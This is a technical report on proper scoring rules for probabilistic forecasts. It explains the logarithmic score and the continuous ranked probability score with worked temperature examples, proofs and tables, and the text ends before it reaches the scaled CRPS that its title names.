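# Choosing between the logarithmic score and the scaled continuous ranked probability score for probabilistic forecasts

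## What a proper scoring rule is and what forms a forecast can take

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed, rather than a single number. A scoring rule grades the forecast by turning that distribution and the value later observed into one number. Meteorologists, economists and statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasts, and people who build forecasting models also train them by minimising these scores. Three scoring rules matter most in this report. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) depends on how far the forecast distribution was from the observed value. The scaled CRPS (SCRPS), which David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed in 2023, adjusts the CRPS for how spread out the forecast is.

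Proper scoring rules began with weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that would not reward dishonest forecasts. Brier's score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and James Matheson and Robert Winkler proposed the CRPS in 1976. The general theory in use today comes from *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007.

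### A forecast as a distribution

Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's noon temperature to follow a normal distribution with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. We can describe this predictive distribution by its density or its cumulative distribution function. The density is the height of the bell curve, about 0.20 per degree at 15 °C and 0.12 per degree at 17 °C. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not heights, and the area between 14 and 16 °C is 38%. The cumulative distribution function gives the probability that the temperature will be at or below a given value, which is 50% for 15 °C and 84% for 17 °C. The temperature at which this function reaches 90%, about 17.6 °C, is the 90% quantile.

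A forecast gives a distribution for tomorrow's temperature, but we will observe only one value, say 18 °C. That value does not prove the forecast wrong, since the distribution allowed for it, and it does not reveal the distribution we suppose it was drawn from. A score can therefore be trusted only on average, which is why propriety is defined as a condition on the average score.

### Propriety

Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when y occurs, and S(F, G) for its expected value when y comes from the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

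S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all distributions F and G in the class under consideration,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when F = G. A forecaster who believes G then has nothing to gain, in expectation, by reporting anything else. The condition matters just as much with no human involved, because an algorithm that tunes a model will exploit a bad score more thoroughly than a person would. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, stresses that propriety belongs to the formula alone. One can check it without any data, and without believing that the weather has a true distribution at all.

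Throughout this report, as in the inequality, a score is a loss, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas appear here with the sign reversed. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the observation, does not change how forecasts for the same cases rank.

Some sensible-looking scores fail the test. One is the negative of the density at the observed value, so that more density where the temperature landed gives a lower loss. Another is the squared error divided by the forecast variance, which seems to measure each error against the uncertainty the forecaster reported. Suppose the true distribution of the temperature is the normal one above, with standard deviation 2, and the forecaster gets the mean right but reports a standard deviation s. The expected density at the observation is 1/√(2π(4 + s²)), which grows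 as s shrinks. The expected squared error over variance is 4/s², which falls towards zero as s grows. The table gives both expected losses for three values of s, alongside the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms) and the CRPS.

| Reported standard deviation | Minus the density | Squared error ÷ variance | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −0.178 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 1.22 °C |
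| 2 °C (the truth) | −0.141 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 1.13 °C |
| 4 °C | −0.089 | 0.25 | 2.43 | 1.31 °C |

A forecaster gets the best density score by overstating certainty and the best variance-weighted error by understating it. Only the last two columns have their minimum at the truth. Adding a penalty for width fixes the variance-weighted error, since 4/s² + 2 log s is smallest at exactly s = 2. The result is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which appears in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python library scoringrules. It is proper for all forecasts with a finite mean and variance, but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the mean and standard deviation, and distributions with quite different shapes can share both. Not every penalty for width makes a score proper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion from the statistical literature that adds the forecast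 variance to the squared error, and under it the best forecast is a single point with no uncertainty.

Gneiting and Raftery also tested the density score on 16,015 real two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. Each forecast was an ensemble of five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the five runs, and looked for the r with the best average score. The runs were too close together. The root mean square error of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars, 1.55 times the typical ensemble standard deviation of 2.13, so a sound score should be best at an r well above 1. The density score was best at r = 0.05. A related score, the probability that the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the observation,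 was best at 0.02, and other researchers had already used that kind of score to assess ensembles. A weather service that chose r by either score would have issued near-certain forecasts from an ensemble that was already overconfident.

### Entropy and divergence

Even the perfect forecast has a positive expected CRPS in the table, because the temperature is uncertain. Statisticians call this unavoidable part, H(G) = S(G, G), the entropy of the score. What a forecast loses beyond it is the divergence,

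d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G),

which for a strictly proper score is zero when F = G and positive otherwise. For the logarithmic score these are two familiar quantities from information theory, Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the CRPS the entropy is half the expected spread, where the expected spread is the mean distance between two independent draws from the distribution, and the divergence is the integral of the squared gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.

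We cannot compute a divergence directly from data because G is unknown. But the entropy term is the same for two forecasts of the same cases, so it cancels when we subtract one average score from the other, and the result estimates the difference in divergences.

Entropy functions can also be used to construct new scores. Gneiting and Raftery proved that, under mild regularity conditions, a score is strictly proper exactly when it is generated by a strictly concave entropy function (convex in their convention, where higher scores are better). There are infinitely many such functions and therefore infinitely many strictly proper scores, so choosing among them requires a criterion besides propriety.

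### Agreement on the truth, disagreement on everything else

All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution first in expectation, but they can disagree about the order of the other forecasts. Of the two forecasts in the table besides the honest one, the logarithmic score prefers the one that is too wide, with a divergence of 0.32 against 0.81 for the one that is too narrow. The CRPS reverses that order, with divergences of 0.18 °C for the wide forecast and 0.09 °C for the narrow one. These are expected values, so more data would only make the disagreement more certain. The example is Du's, rescaled to the temperature forecast. In the general form, the truth is a standard normal and the two forecasts have standard deviations σ and 1/σ. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, gives both forecasts exactly the same expected score. Du warns against generalising from this example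 about which scores favour wide forecasts.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives sufficient conditions for every proper score to rank two forecasters the same way: both use correctly specified models, neither model contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more. If any one of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

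*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates two forecasters who meet the conditions. Each of 10,000 rounds drew μ from a standard normal distribution and then an observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and gave the right distribution. The other ignored μ and always gave a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct forecast for someone who does not know μ. The informed forecaster had the better (lower) result on both scores, with 1.41 against 1.75 on the logarithmic score and 0.56 against 0.78 on the CRPS. Two flawed forecasters who knew μ but distorted it came in between, in the same order on both scores, though no theorem required the scores to agree about those two. All four forecasters looked nearly the same on a common diagnostic that checks whether observations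 fall evenly across the quantiles of the forecasts.

Forecasts outside simulations rarely satisfy Patton's conditions. Patton compared inflation forecasts, which are single numbers meant as means, from the Federal Reserve's staff, a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers. Squared error ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The rankings changed under other losses that are equally valid for a mean but penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should announce the exact loss in advance. Following that advice requires some way of choosing a loss. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on this choice as very sparse compared with the large body of work on which scores are proper.

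### Comparing finished forecasts and training a model

In forecast comparison, the distributions are already fixed. We average each forecaster's scores over a set of cases and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the cases must be the same for every forecaster, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others.

The average score can also be used to train a forecasting model. Minimum-score estimation starts with a family of distributions with adjustable parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network that maps an input to a distribution, and chooses the θ that minimises the average score over past data. With the logarithmic score, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. If some θ reproduces the true distribution, then under regularity conditions minimising any strictly proper score will recover it, given enough data. With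 limited data, the scores lead to different estimates, and Waghmare and Ziegel add that they also differ widely in how hard they are to compute.

Usually no θ reproduces the truth. Training with each score then leads to the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth, as that score defines divergence, and these members differ. For the sea-level pressure data, Gneiting and Raftery fitted a single parameter, r, with four proper scores and got 1.62 (CRPS), 1.84 (spherical), 2.18 (quadratic) and 2.41 (logarithmic). All four values correct the overconfident ensemble, but the logarithmic score gives a standard deviation about 50% larger than the CRPS does.

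Training a forecasting model on the score that will later be used to evaluate it can improve its performance on new data by that score. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that the benefit depends on how the true process, the assumed model and the score fit together. They also found that, where the three are compatible, the benefit is larger the further the assumed model is from the true process.

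### The forms in which forecasts arrive

The choice of score also depends on the form of the forecast. A formula for the density lets one derive the distribution function, the quantiles, random draws and the mean. The density cannot always be recovered from these other forms, and fewer scores can be computed for a forecast given in a less informative form.

- A formula for the density admits all the scores above. The logarithmic score needs one evaluation of the formula. The CRPS has a closed form for the normal and many other standard families, and otherwise takes numerical integration or sampling.
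- A distribution function is enough for the CRPS even where no ordinary density exists. Rainfall is the standard case, since a forecast may put a 60% probability on exactly zero. If the forecaster gives only a few quantiles, the quantile score applies: for the 90% quantile it charges 0.9 per unit when the observation lies above the quoted value and 0.1 per unit when it lies below. For a central 90% interval the matching score is the width of the interval plus twenty times the distance by which the observation falls outside it.
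- A set of samples is what weather ensembles, simulations and many generative models produce. The CRPS and the SCRPS consist of average distances, which one can estimate from the draws. The logarithmic score needs a density, so someone has to construct one from the draws first, and the score then depends partly on that construction.
- A single number admits squared error if it stands for the mean and absolute error if it stands for the median. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so one can compare such a forecast with a probabilistic one on the same scale. The SCRPS has no value here, because its formula divides by the expected spread, and the expected spread of a single point is zero.

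## Scoring a density: the logarithmic score

For a forecast F with density f, the logarithmic score of an observation y is

S(F, y) = −log f(y).

A higher density at the value that occurred gives a lower loss. Meteorologists often call this loss the ignorance score. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Figures below are in nats unless otherwise noted.

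For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

log σ + z²/2 + ½ log 2π, where z = (y − μ)/σ.

The first term grows with the width of the forecast. The second is half the squared error, with the error measured in standard deviations of the forecast. The third is a constant, about 0.92.

| z | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.38 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
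| 1 | −0.88 | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.92 | 3.61 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 5.42 | 6.11 | 6.81 |

The logarithmic score can be negative because a density can exceed 1. Changing the unit of measurement shifts every forecast's score by the same amount, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

For the temperature forecast with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, an observation of 18 °C gives a z of 1.5 and a score of 0.69 + 1.13 + 0.92 = 2.74. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 °C would score 5.42 and one of 4 °C would score 2.59. The best standard deviation for a single observation equals the size of the error, here 3 °C, which scores 2.52. Over many observations, the best constant σ is the root mean square error. If σ is fixed in advance, only the squared errors can change, so minimising the score is the same as least squares.

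### Why the true density scores best

Suppose y comes from a distribution G with density g. The expected loss of F beyond that of G is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

S(F, G) − S(G, G) = ∫ g(y) log[g(y)/f(y)] dy.

The proof that it is never negative needs one inequality: log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = f(y)/g(y) and integrate over the values where g is positive:

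−∫ g log(f/g) dy ≥ −∫ g (f/g − 1) dy = 1 − ∫ f dy ≥ 0.

The last step holds because a density integrates to 1 over the whole line, and so to at most 1 over part of it. Both inequalities become equalities only if f and g agree, except on a set of values with probability zero, so the score is strictly proper. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) also requires the densities to have finite entropy. Without this condition, the subtraction at the start could involve infinities.

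The divergence is not symmetric in F and G. If the true distribution is normal and the forecast is uniform on an interval, the divergence is infinite, because outcomes can fall where the forecast density is zero. The divergence is finite if the true distribution is uniform on an interval and the forecast is normal.

### Likelihood, information and betting

The likelihood of a model with parameters θ is the product of the densities it gave to the observations, f(y₁) × f(y₂) × … × f(yₙ). Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum of logarithmic scores, so training on this score is the same as maximum likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute much of the historical success of maximum likelihood to its closed-form estimates for many standard families and its asymptotic optimality under mild conditions. Asymptotic optimality means that with enough data and a correct model, no regular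 alternative is more precise.

The score's connection to information is easiest to see with discrete outcomes. An event given a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits when it happens, which is the length of the binary code an efficient coder would assign to it. For densities, the difference between two forecasters' scores can also be read in bits. Du describes an average advantage of one bit as placing twice the probability on the outcome. This factor of two is a geometric mean, because the score averages logarithms of ratios.

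Du also explains the difference in logarithmic scores in terms of money, using Kelly betting. A gambler spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and a bookmaker sets fair odds from a different forecast. Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by the gambler's probability for the actual outcome divided by the bookmaker's, so the logarithm of the wealth grows by the difference in logarithmic scores. In the earlier simulation of an informed and an uninformed forecaster, the expected difference was half a bit. An informed gambler betting against uninformed odds would therefore typically multiply their wealth by √2 each round, a gain of about 41%.

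### Locality

The logarithmic score uses the forecast density at the observed value and nothing else about the forecast. Statisticians call such a score local. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score for a continuous quantity has the form

−a log f(y) + k(y), with a ≥ 0.

The logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that depends on the forecast density solely through its value at the observed outcome, up to the choice of unit and an added term k(y), which does not affect rankings.

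Waghmare and Ziegel sketch a short proof. Write the local score as s(y, f(y)), and let s′ be its derivative with respect to the density. Its entropy is H(F) = ∫ s(x, f(x)) f(x) dx. The theorem that generates proper scores from concave entropy functions also gives a recipe for recovering the score: differentiate H with respect to the density at y, then add the constant that makes the expected score under F equal to H(F). Here the recipe yields

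s(y, f(y)) + f(y) s′(y, f(y)) − ∫ f(x)² s′(x, f(x)) dx.

This must equal the original score, s(y, f(y)), so the other two terms cancel. The integral does not depend on y, so f(y) s′(y, f(y)) must take the same value c at every y. Two densities that are equal at some point must have the same c, which makes c the same for all densities. Therefore s′(y, u) = c/u, and s(y, u) is c log u plus a term that depends only on y. If the score is a loss, c must be zero or negative for the score to be proper.

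The theorem does not extend to yes-or-no events. For these, the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other, so the Brier score counts as local too. The theorem also does not rule out scores that use both the height of the density and its derivatives at the observed value.

Bernardo thought a good score should be local, at least for judging a scientist's conclusions, because what should count is the probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery reply that this "seems subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists had argued for scores that are sensitive to distance, because a local score gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to low, medium and high river levels, and the level turns out to be high. Forecasts of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both score −log 0.1 = 2.30,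 although the second put most of its probability on the level next to the correct one.

The complaint that the logarithmic score ignores distance has less force for a normal forecast. The normal density falls with distance from the mean, so a near miss scores better than a distant one. The score ignores distance only to the extent that the forecast's probability or density is unrelated to distance, as with categories or several separate peaks.

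Du answers with examples in which a forecast that almost ruled out the outcome gets the better non-local score. The quadratic score, for which lower is better, is the integral of the squared density minus twice the density at the observation. The integral is larger for narrow forecasts. Du compares a normal forecast with mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5 against one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If the observation is −4.5, the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.28. The second scores better even though its mean is 7.5 units from the observation and its density there is less than one ten-billionth of the first's.

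Du's example for the CRPS uses two forecasts with two peaks each. In a version with flat blocks, forecast A spreads its probability evenly over the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecast B has the same shape moved one unit to the right, so one of its blocks runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If 0 occurs, A gave it zero density and B gave it a density of 0.5. The logarithmic score is infinite for A and 0.69 for B, yet the CRPS is better for A, at 0.42 against 0.54. The CRPS of a given forecast is lowest when the observation falls at its median, even if the forecast gave that value zero density. This can also lead to a poor fit. If every observation lies close to 0 and only the centre of the two-peaked shape can be adjusted, minimising the CRPS places the gap between the peaks over the data.

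Gneiting and Raftery consider sensitivity to distance particularly desirable when forecasts have several peaks, the same case in which Du finds it harmful. Which view fits depends on what the forecast is for. B put half its probability around the outcome and half about two units away, while A put all of its probability about one unit away. Someone betting on the exact value would want B, but someone whose losses rise in proportion to distance would slightly prefer A, because its mean distance from the outcome is 1, compared with 1.125 for B.

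### When the observed value had zero density

If a forecaster says tomorrow's temperature will lie between 10 and 17 °C, and it turns out to be 18 °C, the logarithmic score is infinite. One such mistake makes the forecaster's average score infinite, however accurate their other forecasts are. If two forecasters each make one, both averages are infinite and can't be used to rank them.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, defends the logarithmic score as the measure that is additive, depends only on what was physically observed, and is strictly proper. Anyone who accepts these three requirements must also accept the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. Probability theory also supports this penalty, because a model's likelihood is a product of the probabilities it gave to what happened, so a single zero makes the likelihood zero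 however well the model does later.

Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities. He argued that calling an extremely improbable event impossible should not incur an infinite penalty. If an event's true probability is one in a million, a forecaster who says 0 has an infinite expected logarithmic score, while one who says 50% has an expected score of 0.69. The Brier score reverses the order, with expected losses of 0.000001 and 0.25. The first forecaster is clearly more useful for most everyday decisions, but an insurer or a nuclear regulator may need the forecast precisely to distinguish one in a million from never.

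Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, favors the logarithmic score because of such cases, explaining that forecasting "consequential tail events" is one of its key goals. It nevertheless limits the penalty. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all of its current scores derive from the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Probabilities for yes-or-no questions must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%. For continuous questions, Metaculus adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast and caps densities at about 35, on a scale where a flat forecast over the question's range has density 1. Written as a loss, the score then ranges only from about −3.6 to 4.6. These limits prevent forecasters from honestly reporting extreme beliefs, such as a probability of one in a million. Good Judgment Open, a similar platform, uses the Brier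 score instead.

A normal forecast's density is never exactly zero, but double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero about 39 standard deviations from the mean. Software should therefore compute log σ + z²/2 + ½ log 2π directly, which remains finite, instead of taking the logarithm of a computed density.

### What the score needs from a forecast

The logarithmic score requires computing a normalised density (one that integrates to 1) at the observed value. The last step of the proof of propriety used normalisation. Without it, a model could lower its loss without limit by multiplying its density by ever larger numbers.

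Many flexible models specify a density only up to a constant. They define f(y) = exp(η(y))/Z, where η may be a neural network and Z is the integral of exp(η) over all possible values. The logarithmic score is then −η(y) + log Z. The first term is cheap, but Z depends on the model's parameters, so training requires it again after each update, and in many dimensions the integral is out of reach. A remedy that Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005 replaces the logarithmic score with one built from derivatives. For a single quantity it is

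(log f)″(y) + ½ [(log f)′(y)]².

Since log Z does not depend on y, differentiating with respect to y removes it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this score is strictly proper for sufficiently smooth densities and that it underlies recent advances in generative modelling. It still requires a formula for η, which is not available from a model that produces only random draws.

**Point masses.** If a rainfall forecast gives a 60% probability to exactly zero, the logarithmic score can be extended to use that probability on dry days and the density on wet days. A dry day then scores −log 0.6 = 0.51, and a wet day with rainfall y scores −log(0.4 g(y)), where g is the density of the amount given that it rains. Every forecaster has to follow the same convention. An ordinary density gives zero probability to a rainfall of exactly zero, so a forecaster who submits one gets an infinite score on the first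 dry day. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge the extension but find it more compelling to define scores through the distribution function. When an outcome falls outside the range of a continuous question, Metaculus similarly scores the total probability that the forecast placed beyond that bound.

**Rounded data.** Suppose a weather station reports temperatures to the nearest 0.1 °C. A forecaster could concentrate the probability of each 0.1-degree interval in a spike 0.001 °C wide around the value the station would report. This raises the density at every reportable value a hundredfold and lowers every score by log 100 = 4.6, although the forecast contains no new information about the weather. Narrower spikes would lower the scores further. By comparison, knowing the true mean improved the score by only 0.35 in the simulation of the two forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery report that the score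 encouraged artificially high densities at the target values in a 2005 machine-learning competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. Forecasters can be scored instead on the probability of the whole rounding interval, −log[F(y + 0.05) − F(y − 0.05)], which the spikes leave unchanged.

**Unbounded densities in training.** A fitted density can also have a spike at a training observation. Suppose we fit 100 temperatures with a mixture of two normal distributions. One component has 99% of the weight, mean 15 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The other has 1% of the weight and is centred exactly on one training observation of 15.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.001 °C. Compared with using the broad component alone, this raises the total loss on the other 99 observations by 1.0, as long as none of them falls inside the spike, and lowers the loss on the chosen observation by 3.0.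 Each further tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the loss by about 2.3 more, so the total loss goes to minus infinity as the spike narrows. Propriety does not prevent this, because it concerns the expected score on new draws from the true distribution, and a new draw will almost never land in the spike.

A single normal distribution fitted to values that are not all equal avoids this problem, because z² grows without bound at the observations away from the mean as σ shrinks toward zero. The problem does arise for a network that outputs a separate mean and standard deviation for each input, if the network is flexible enough to pass exactly through a training point. The usual precaution is a lower limit on σ. Scoring the probability of a rounding interval also works, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

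## Scoring by distance: the continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS uses the forecast's distribution function F instead of its density. The observation y has a distribution function too, a step that is 0 below y and 1 from y upward. Write 1{y ≤ t} for the value of this step at t. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two functions, integrated over all t:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

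Matheson and Winkler usually get the credit for the continuous ranked probability score, though *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) cites a 1974 definition by Brown. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) calls the score the most commonly used scoring rule for real-valued outcomes.

### Three forms of the same score

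For any threshold t, F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below t, and the step function is 1 if the outcome was at or below t and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between the two is the Brier score for that threshold, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

The earlier temperature forecast had a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the observed temperature was 18 °C. The forecast gave a 69% probability to a temperature at or below 16 °C. That did not happen, so the Brier score at this threshold is 0.48. At 17 °C the probability was 84%, and the Brier score is 0.71. At 20 °C the probability was 99.4% and the event did happen, so the Brier score is almost zero. Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 1.99 °C, nearly all of it from thresholds below 18 °C.

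The third form uses two independent draws from the forecast, X and X′:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

To see that it agrees with the other two, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that lie between them. An expected distance is therefore the probability that a threshold separates the two numbers, integrated over all thresholds. A threshold t separates X from X′ with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), and half of this is F(t)(1 − F(t)). It separates X from y with probability F(t) if t is below y, and 1 − F(t) otherwise. Subtracting gives

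- F − F(1 − F) = F² for thresholds below y,
- (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)² for thresholds at or above y.

These are the squared gaps in the first formula. The CRPS also equals twice the quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Arnold and colleagues credit this form to Laio and Tamea, though their printed formula lacks the factor of two.

The threshold form is useful for diagnosis because the average CRPS over many cases is the integral of the average Brier scores, so a plot of Brier score against threshold shows at which temperatures a forecaster does badly. Several researchers have split the Brier score at each threshold into miscalibration, ability to discriminate between cases, and the uncertainty of the outcomes, then integrated each part over the thresholds. Arnold and colleagues object that this treats each threshold in isolation. They instead recalibrate whole distributions,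 replacing each forecast with one fitted to the outcomes under the constraint that higher forecasts stay higher. They measure miscalibration by how much this lowers the average CRPS.

### Error and spread

In the expectation form, the first term is the average distance from a draw from the forecast to the observation. The second term offsets this by half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast. The table shows both terms for the forecaster from the first section, who has the right mean but reports various standard deviations when the true standard deviation is 2 °C.

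| Reported standard deviation | Expected distance to the observation | Half the expected spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C (a single number) | 1.60 °C | 0 °C | 1.60 °C |
| 1 °C | 1.78 °C | 0.56 °C | 1.22 °C |
| 2 °C (the truth) | 2.26 °C | 1.13 °C | 1.13 °C |
| 4 °C | 3.57 °C | 2.26 °C | 1.31 °C |

If the score had only its first term, the forecaster would do best to report a single number, the median. The credit for spread removes that incentive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which uses the CRPS to grade the predictions of economic theories, explains that spread is penalized only where the outcomes do not cover it.

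The weight must be exactly one half. With a weight of 0.4, the best standard deviation to report in this example would be 1.4 °C, and with 0.6 it would be 3.2 °C. With a weight of about 0.71 or more, no standard deviation is best, because a wider forecast always scores better.

The distances also have to be absolute rather than squared. With squared distances, the first term becomes the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance, and the second becomes that same variance. The variances cancel, leaving a score that is proper but depends only on the mean of the forecast.

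### Divergence and strict propriety

Suppose that y comes from a distribution G. At threshold t the step is 1 with probability G(t), so the expected squared gap is

F² − 2FG + G = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) integrates this identity over t to obtain the expected CRPS:

∫ (F − G)² dt + ∫ G(1 − G) dt.

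Only the first integral, the divergence, depends on the forecast. It is never negative. If it is zero, F and G agree at almost every t, and therefore everywhere, because distribution functions are right-continuous. The second integral is the entropy, which is half the expected spread of G.

The conclusion holds only if the entropy is finite, which is true exactly when G has a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean. If the observations follow it, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so the expected score can't distinguish the true distribution from any other forecast. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call the CRPS proper for all distributions on the real line, but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean.

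Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the CRPS divergence is unchanged when F and G are swapped. Waghmare and Ziegel show that its square root is a true distance between distributions. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric divergence only if it has the form of the CRPS, possibly with another suitable measure of dissimilarity in place of |x − x′|. Squaring the difference between the distribution functions also removes its sign. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that, in expectation, the CRPS does not distinguish between forecasts whose distribution functions differ from the true one by the same integrated squared amount.

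### The normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both expectations have closed forms. The difference X − X′ is normal with standard deviation √2 σ, so half its expected size is σ/√π. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal, the result is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

| z | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
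|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 2.91 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 2.44 | 4.87 | 9.75 |

Changing σ multiplies every row of this table by the same factor, whereas it added the same amount to every row of the corresponding table for the logarithmic score. If the forecast is correct, its expected score is σ/√π, about 0.564 for σ = 1 and 1.13 for σ = 2. Harder cases therefore have larger expected scores. Bolin and Wallin examine this dependence on scale in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019).

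Far from the mean, the CRPS is close to |y − μ| − 0.56σ, so it grows linearly with the error, whereas the logarithmic score grows with its square. For a single observation with an error of 3 °C, the logarithmic score is lowest at a standard deviation of 3 °C, while the CRPS is lowest at 3/√(log 2), or about 3.6 °C, where it equals 1.78 °C.

scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions* lists closed forms for other families, among them the logistic, gamma, log-normal and Student's t distributions and mixtures of normals.

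### Probability near the observation

Suppose two forecasts are made for a temperature that turns out to be 18 °C. Forecast A spreads its probability evenly from 16 to 20 °C. Forecast B keeps the half of that probability between 17 and 19 °C but moves the quarter on each side 5 °C further out, to 11–12 °C and 24–25 °C. Both have a density of 0.25 at 18 °C, so both have a logarithmic score of 1.39. The CRPS is 0.33 °C for A and 0.96 °C for B.

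Meteorologists called this property sensitivity to distance before the CRPS existed. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) gives the definition that Staël von Holstein proposed in 1970 for ordered categories. One forecast is more distant from the outcome than another if we can turn it into the other by moving probability towards the outcome. A score is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always does worse. The CRPS satisfies the continuous version. Moving probability towards y from below lowers F at thresholds below y, and moving it towards y from above lowers 1 − F at thresholds above y. The score is the integral of the squares of these two quantities, so it must fall.

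The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, is the counterpart of the CRPS for ordered categories. It adds up the squared differences between the cumulative probabilities of the forecast and those of the outcome. It gives different scores to the two river forecasts that tied on the logarithmic score. When the level was high, the forecast centred on "medium" scored 0.82 and the one centred on "low" scored 1.45.

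*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) has an example in which the forecasts already agree on the most likely outcome. Three forecasters divide a wind farm's possible output into five equal intervals, and each gives 60% to the middle one, where the output then falls. The logarithmic score is 0.51 for all three. The ranked probability score, averaged over the four boundaries between intervals and written as a loss, depends on where they put the other 40%:

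| Where the other 40% went | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|
| The two neighbouring intervals | 0.020 |
| All four other intervals equally | 0.025 |
| The two outermost intervals | 0.040 |

The quadratic score also distinguishes among these forecasts, but not by distance. It prefers the even split and ties the other two.

Sensitivity to distance ranks two forecasts only when one is closer to the observation on both sides. In Du's pair of two-peaked forecasts, one was closer on the left and the other on the right, so the definition does not rank them. The CRPS does, but only by weighing the advantage on one side against the disadvantage on the other.

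### Units and point forecasts

The CRPS has the same units as the data, so the score of a temperature forecast is in degrees, such as 1.99 °C. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, among scores built like the CRPS from a measure of dissimilarity, only the CRPS and its constant multiples have two properties: shifting the forecast and the outcome by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, and rescaling both by a positive factor multiplies the score by that factor.

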